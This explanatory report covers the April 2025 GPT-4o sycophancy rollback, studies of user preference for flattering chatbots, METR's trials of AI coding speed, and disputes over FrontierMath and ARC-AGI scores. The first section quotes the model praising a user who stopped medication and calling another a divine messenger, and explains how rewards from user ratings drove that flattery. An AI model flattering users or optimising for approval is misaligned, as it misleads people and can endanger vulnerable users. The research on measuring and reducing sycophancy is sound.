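OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some soon posted alarming replies, including several quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." After an hour of conversation, it insisted to another user that they were a divine messenger.

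Some of these users may have told ChatGPT to play along, but OpenAI confirmed the fault. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, though the company gave no figure for how often. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

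### How a thumbs-up became a reward

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

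OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but a simplified example shows how a modest change could have a large effect. Suppose that there are only two signals, and that w is the weight on user feedback:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × feedback score

In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If user feedback has a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses at a weight of one third, so two changes that each add 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

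The feedback signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model, wrote that the system message it launched with had unintended effects. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way before, despite collecting it for years. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, and attributes the update's problems to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

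### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. Both sets of results looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

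The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to training. If people approve of flattery, a model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval. A larger test would not have helped, because users did like the update and more data would only have confirmed it. By contrast, more data would eventually have revealed the Claude Code bug, which was hard to detect because it affected a small share of sessions.

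Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on the positive metrics over their impressions and released the update. Willison considered this the biggest mistake. It looks that way in hindsight, but OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

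Users therefore provided evidence both by clicking a rating button and by posting their conversations. The average of the clicks showed that users were pleased, but not why. Posting a conversation let strangers who had not been flattered read it. Someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant is badly placed to rate the answer, but almost anyone else can see what is wrong with it. OpenAI used both the ratings and the posts, but it had the posts only after the release.

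### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

The risk was known before 2025. According to Georgetown Law, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2023 by testing preference models, which developers train to predict human ratings, on 266 common misconceptions. The models often scored a well-written answer that supported the misconception above a more accurate one. Newer experiments have asked people directly and measured how the answers affect their judgement.

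*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the top reply on Reddit said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

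The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those who got the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

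When the researchers varied warmth separately, it made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a friendly tone does not explain the change in their judgement. But the experiments compared approving responses with disapproving ones, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled models and choose which to keep talking to. One model was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic model won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging model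 more often said that it gave objective advice.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 3,285 participants that people also preferred chatbots that validated their views in political conversations. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that people enjoyed the conversations because of this validation.

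This preference seems to have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create four versions of one model and had 200 people discuss public policy with them. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, while the ordinary version scored 4.41. Two versions told to be more sycophantic did no better than the ordinary one. A satisfaction survey could not have distinguished the ordinary version from the most sycophantic one, but their accuracy differed widely when a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong answer. The ordinary version still answered 59.6% of questions correctly and the most sycophantic 8.7%, compared with 81.9% for the version told to put accuracy first.

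Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so their participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. Participants may also have rated the accurate version lower because of its manner. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems with a chatbot, gives a more direct example of a correct answer getting a bad rating. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

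### When a sycophantic model still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the most substantial counter-evidence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants stated their initial leaning and then, in some rounds, discussed the decision with a model. About 62% of the considerations the model raised supported the participant's leaning, so it was measurably sycophantic. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

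This is probably because even a one-sided adviser mentions some things the user has overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, and the moderating effect almost vanished. Participants rated this version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points out of 5. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise, and that ordinary models may already flatter them about as much as they want.

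These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because choosing an investment involves less pride than deciding whether to apologize to a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake. Even on impersonal problems, the benefit isn't guaranteed. In Batista and Griffiths' *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, much as a deliberately sycophantic one did.

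### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the April update, but the earlier version of GPT-4o that replaced it also had devoted users. OpenAI removed that version in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who complained that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited it with helping them through depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days of removing it.

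OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. Others built their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). At the time, OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model.

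The company justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand if it counts people on free accounts, who could not choose the model. Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. But the protesters were clearly a small minority, and the petition could not measure how everyone else felt.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's blind comparison, participants rated the newer GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o, by 0.18 points out of 5, and more enjoyable, by 0.12. They were also about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same model again after using GPT-5.2. The protesters may still have been right about their own experience, since a few minutes discussing an economic decision with a chatbot can't reproduce months of confiding in one. Some also had practical reasons, such as using GPT-4o to develop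 creative ideas. But grief at losing a model is evidence of attachment, which people can also feel toward a model that gives them worse advice.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. These measures address the mistakes OpenAI had described, but Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

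OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but this may help less than it sounds. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a model. Those with the sycophantic model consistently found it more helpful than others found the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). A company tracking only satisfaction with its chatbot over those weeks would have judged the sycophantic model a success.

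### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Independent tests show no steady improvement across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

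The comparison of 54 models covers only each model's first reply, which may be too early to see sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations, with another model playing a user who pushes back. In these conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. The models failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra among the lowest at 27.4%. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

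They also used 110 further scenarios to measure whether the models responded badly to the user's feelings, for example by ignoring them. The table gives failure rates for two of the models under their ordinary instructions, under instructions to put accuracy first, and under instructions to be both accurate and warm.

| Model and type of failure | Ordinary | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
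|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, response to feelings | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, response to feelings | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |

A developer could therefore remove much of the sycophancy without making its model cold. But the researchers tuned the last set of instructions to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

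The answer also depends on what a test counts as sycophancy. Gemini has ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that checks whether models abandon correct answers, but as the least sycophantic on one that looks at how they validate people. Sycophancy also varies by subject. According to figures quoted by Willison, Anthropic found it in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both well above other topics. GPT-6 Astra's result is encouraging for OpenAI, but Pulipaka and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and outsiders can no longer run the April 2025 version to see how it would have scored.

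## METR's trials of felt and measured coding speed

One way to check programmers' reports that an AI tool makes them faster is to time their work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did this in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. The tools in that trial are long out of date, and METR's later evidence points to a speed-up. The size of the speed-up is still uncertain, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

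### What programmers expected and what METR measured

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

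They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The table shows each estimate applied to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
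| METR's measurement | +19% | 71 minutes |

METR calculated the last figure from the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is unexplained variation. The effect of AI is β, and a β of about 0.17 means tasks took 19% longer. By chance, the tasks assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, and including F corrects for this. Without that correction, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

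### Why they misjudged their speed

The programmers misjudged how much AI had helped, but they were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. They also kept accurate records. On the tasks that METR checked against screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own times and 25% by the recordings.

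To judge how much time AI saved, a programmer has to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. People probably base their guess on what they already believed. In this trial, the average estimate fell only from 24% to 20% after weeks of using the tools.

Programmers may also have mistaken lower effort for higher speed. One told METR that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Time spent waiting for the AI is also easy to discount, especially for someone who spends it on Twitter, as one participant did. However, waiting took only about 4% of the time in the recordings METR labelled, so removing it would still have left tasks roughly 14% longer than without AI. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took another 9%.

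After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Some may have accepted working more slowly because it was more comfortable, which is reasonable but doesn't make them more productive.

Nobody did the same task both ways, but random assignment should give the two groups a similar mix of tasks, as in Agent Arena. METR could therefore compare the groups' times, a comparison that an individual user lacks.

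METR also had the programmers define their tasks in advance. Otherwise, someone who used AI to split one job into three could have appeared to do more work.

### Objections to the first trial

Sixteen people is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the change in time runs from +2% to +39%, which barely excludes zero, and one of METR's alternative calculations gave a somewhat wider interval. But even +2% is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed in. The trial is therefore much better evidence that they overestimated how much AI helped than that AI slowed them down.

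The participants were also experts in code they knew well, where AI had the least to offer. METR agrees that this matters, and it found a larger slowdown on tasks that the programmers rated as familiar. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the AI often missed. METR says its results are compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had timed 96 Google engineers on a set task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. A set task makes people easier to compare, but it leaves out the knowledge that programmers build up over years on their own projects.

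Some critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience, since only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. METR replied that those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and that it saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one participant known to have more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told METR they had already had more than 100 hours, and that person had slowed down. Together, the two showed roughly no effect, so the trial can't show whether long practice helps.

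Another possible explanation is that the programmers did more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, although chance could explain that difference. If this were the reason for the slowdown, those who said their tasks had grown should have slowed down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

METR has never disputed that the result applies to early-2025 tools. It warned in the paper that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. METR (2025) later explained that it had worried readers would conclude that AI tools were useless, particularly because its own research showed AI completing tasks that take people an hour or two.

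### The programmers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were too unreliable to show how much AI now helps. The raw figures did move towards a speed-up, but the intervals for both groups include the possibility of no effect. Across more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

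The main problem was that more people declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so people gave up less money by refusing. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

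Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks, each of which would take an hour without AI. AI saves nothing on 80 of them and 45 minutes on each of the other 20, so it saves 15% of the total time. If the programmer withholds those 20 from the trial, METR will measure no saving. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the 80 tasks that remain, but the trial can't measure the effect on the 20 that never entered it.

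Some participants also failed to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is. METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds. That seems right for refusals and withheld tasks. But programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running and then found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which could push the estimates either way.

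The refusals show that programmers value AI highly, but not that it makes them faster, since most participants in the first trial kept using a tool that had apparently slowed them down.

METR considered several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning AI to people rather than to tasks would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but participants would risk having to do every task without AI, so even more people might refuse to join. METR could also set the tasks itself, as Google had done.

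### Newer measurements

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

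This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on this task. But everyone in the pilot had AI, so it can't show how either group would have compared with people working without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal, and many programming jobs don't have one.

Work logs cover a wider range of tasks and do not require anyone to stop using AI. In February 2026, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work, and METR divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 from person to person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, which the first trial was not designed to measure.

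METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. When METR compared the judge with people on 34 sessions, the judge usually gave longer times. The logs also omit work that people chose to do without AI and include work that they would have skipped without it. In an internal Anthropic survey, staff estimated that they would otherwise have skipped 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

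Extra work of this kind can make a gain look much larger than it is. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, a gain of 2.5 times. But if the researcher's days were also half coding and half meetings before AI, the old workload would now take five hours instead of eight, a gain of only 1.6 times. The difference comes from additional code that would have taken 12 hours to write without AI and may not have been worth writing.

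Epoch AI, a research organization, applied METR's method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could have in 24 hours without AI. OpenAI had accepted all of this code into the product. But the time estimates again came from AI judges, and output on exceptional days is weak evidence of output on ordinary ones.

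Even programmers who are right that they code faster may overestimate how much this adds to their company's output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more code needed revision.

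### What users and staff report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answer about the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

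METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the first trial made the staff's answers more accurate, but it could also have made them too cautious. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

AI developers use similar surveys as evidence about their own research. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included staff surveys with fewer than 20 respondents, while the card for Claude Mythos used a poll of 130. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and prioritizing the views of managers or productivity researchers over those of individual staff.

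In 2026 METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic through internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis), and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This estimate can't confirm what programmers say about their coding speed, because model improvement also depends on computing power and new ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

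Anthropic's public statement in August was, if anything, cautious, saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic has a reason to report a large speed-up, since it sells a coding tool, but also a reason to report a small one, since it treats faster research as a warning sign.

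### How much a user's estimate is worth now

The table converts the main results into speeds, where 1 means no change. The ranges for the two trials are 95% confidence intervals.

| Evidence | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | Work without AI | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Second trial, returning programmers | Work without AI | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| Second trial, new programmers | Work without AI | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
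| METR staff logs, January 2026 | An AI judge's estimate of time without AI | 1.5–13 |
| Survey, early 2026 | Respondents' own estimates of time without AI | 3 (median) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Work with an older model | 1.8 |

The largest figures come from comparisons with hypothetical work. Some of the gap may still be real, because the second trial did not include many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the tools have improved since. Subtracting the 40-point error of 2025 from what users report today would therefore be a mistake.

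If many users now say that a coding tool makes them faster, they are probably right about at least some of the tasks they choose to give it. Their reports are poor evidence of how many times faster they are, and even weaker evidence for claims about a whole job or company. An AI developer can also get an inflated figure from real answers by surveying enthusiasts and asking about speed rather than value.

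A company that wants better evidence could give a new tool to randomly chosen teams first, let the others keep their current one, and compare how much finished work each group delivers over several months. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would have a reason to refuse. As in METR's pilot, the comparison would measure the gain over the previous tool rather than over no AI, but that gain is usually what a customer deciding whether to upgrade needs to know.

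## Outside re-runs of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI scores

Outsiders can re-run a benchmark, so its score should be easier to check than a programmer's impression of having saved time. But the second score often differs from the first, and readers then have to work out whether the developer exaggerated or the two runs tested different things.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which it had not yet released, and reported that it scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians had written the benchmark's problems for Epoch AI, and no earlier model had solved more than about 2% of them. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could get "over 25%" "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a question,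 as opposed to the power used to train it.

OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results on April 18, with the released model scoring about 10%. Both figures are now out of date, since OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, but the possible causes of the gap between them have come up again in newer disputes.

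Chance can't explain a 15-point gap. Epoch used 290 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180, with a margin of about 6 points.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap either. The released model solved 10% of the 290 problems in the later set, or 29. Even if that set contained all 180 of the earlier problems, and all 29 solved problems were among them, the model would have scored only 16% on the earlier set.

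OpenAI had also changed the model. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different, smaller model. OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

More computing can raise a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 20 of 100 attempts, and its 80 wrong answers are nearly all different. A single attempt will probably fail, but submitting the most common answer from all 100 will succeed. Chen did not say whether OpenAI had used this method or let o3 reason for longer.

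Epoch suggested that OpenAI's harness might have been more powerful too. On a mathematics test, a harness can let the model run short programs to try small cases, and a looser limit on those runs would help.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the gap, because OpenAI never released the December version. Chen's statement was probably true of the system OpenAI had run, and the company's chart that day also showed a lower result close to Epoch's. But the advertised 25% was a poor guide to the product because, as with Llama 4 on Arena, it came from a version that customers could not get.

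### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch may test any model and publish the results. The public learned of the funding only on the day OpenAI announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the funding clearly enough to people, including the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

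A developer that holds the answers could train a model on them. It could also inflate its score, perhaps unintentionally, by picking the best of several versions of the model, as developers can on Arena. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either with o3. Its 10% score in Epoch's test is some evidence against outright memorization, since a model that had memorized the solutions should have scored much higher.

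A held-out set reveals such an advantage. If a model solves 60% of the problems its developer has seen and 20% of equally hard problems the developer hasn't seen, the first score is inflated. Small advantages are harder to detect because, with 50 held-out problems and a true score of 25%, chance alone could move the result by 12 points in either direction. A held-out set also doesn't remove the other causes of o3's gap, because a developer can still run a bigger model for longer on unseen problems.

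Secrecy also makes the scores harder for readers to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that some of the problems proved unexpectedly simple for AI, and that people who can't see the problems can't tell which ones a model has solved. It argues that a rise from 30% to 60% might therefore mean much better mathematical reasoning, or only that the model solved more of the simple problems.

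### Why GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 70.3% and 100%

In November 2026, ARC Prize published a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark puts a model into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. To score well, the model has to work out both and finish each level in few actions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% when ARC Prize tested it in the spring, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

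ARC Prize ranks the leading models only on games it has not published, to reduce the risk that the models have trained on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives this reason for the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize calls the games "semi-private" because it has to send them to the developers' servers during the test. Developers must agree not to keep the data.

ARC Prize also compares scores on the hidden games with scores on the public ones. For outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points and expects the hidden score to be higher because the public games are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored lower on the hidden games (7.8%) than on the public ones (13.3%). The difference is within the limit, but 15 points is a wide limit for a model that scores so low.

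GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores came from different harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

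OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without developers' own settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize began publishing a second score from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing memory.

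The table gives the best published scores on the hidden games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores can both be correct because they describe different systems built around the same model. The 100% score supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, can learn unfamiliar games of this kind and play them about as efficiently as a typical person who finishes them. The 70.3% score supports a comparison between models given the same few tools. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that comparison, so which company can claim to lead depends on the harness.

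The higher score is probably more relevant to customers. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW (The Next Web), notes that any software developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could use the o3 of December 2024. The adapter is also closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness has the advantage of being the same for everyone, but it can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning may hurt them more than other models.

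The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. With reasoning off, the adapter should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from how it handled the game's history. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,332 for maximum effort compared with $26,098 in the standard harness.

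Comparing scores from different columns is misleading. After GPT-6 Astra launched, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its coverage did this too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Neither harness's result supports the further claim that the model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work people do.

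### Reflection 70B

With o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could name plausible reasons for the different scores. Reflection 70B was more troubling because people who downloaded the model still could not reproduce the results its developer had announced.

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, presented the model on September 5, 2024. His team had built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its reasoning and correct errors before giving a final answer. Shumer claimed it scored above 99% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, according to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*. The training data came from Glaive AI, in which he had invested.

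The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* reports that the team had used a program to check whether the training data overlapped with the test questions. That check can catch one cause of an inflated score, but not a mistake in the code that marks the answers.

Users and independent testers immediately tried to repeat the results and failed. Some also found that the version Shumer offered online behaved differently from the files they had downloaded. Five days after the launch, Shumer apologized and wrote, "I got ahead of myself". Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist who discussed the episode for IBM, described people's demands for the model's weights and their attempts to reproduce the scores as "science acting correctly".

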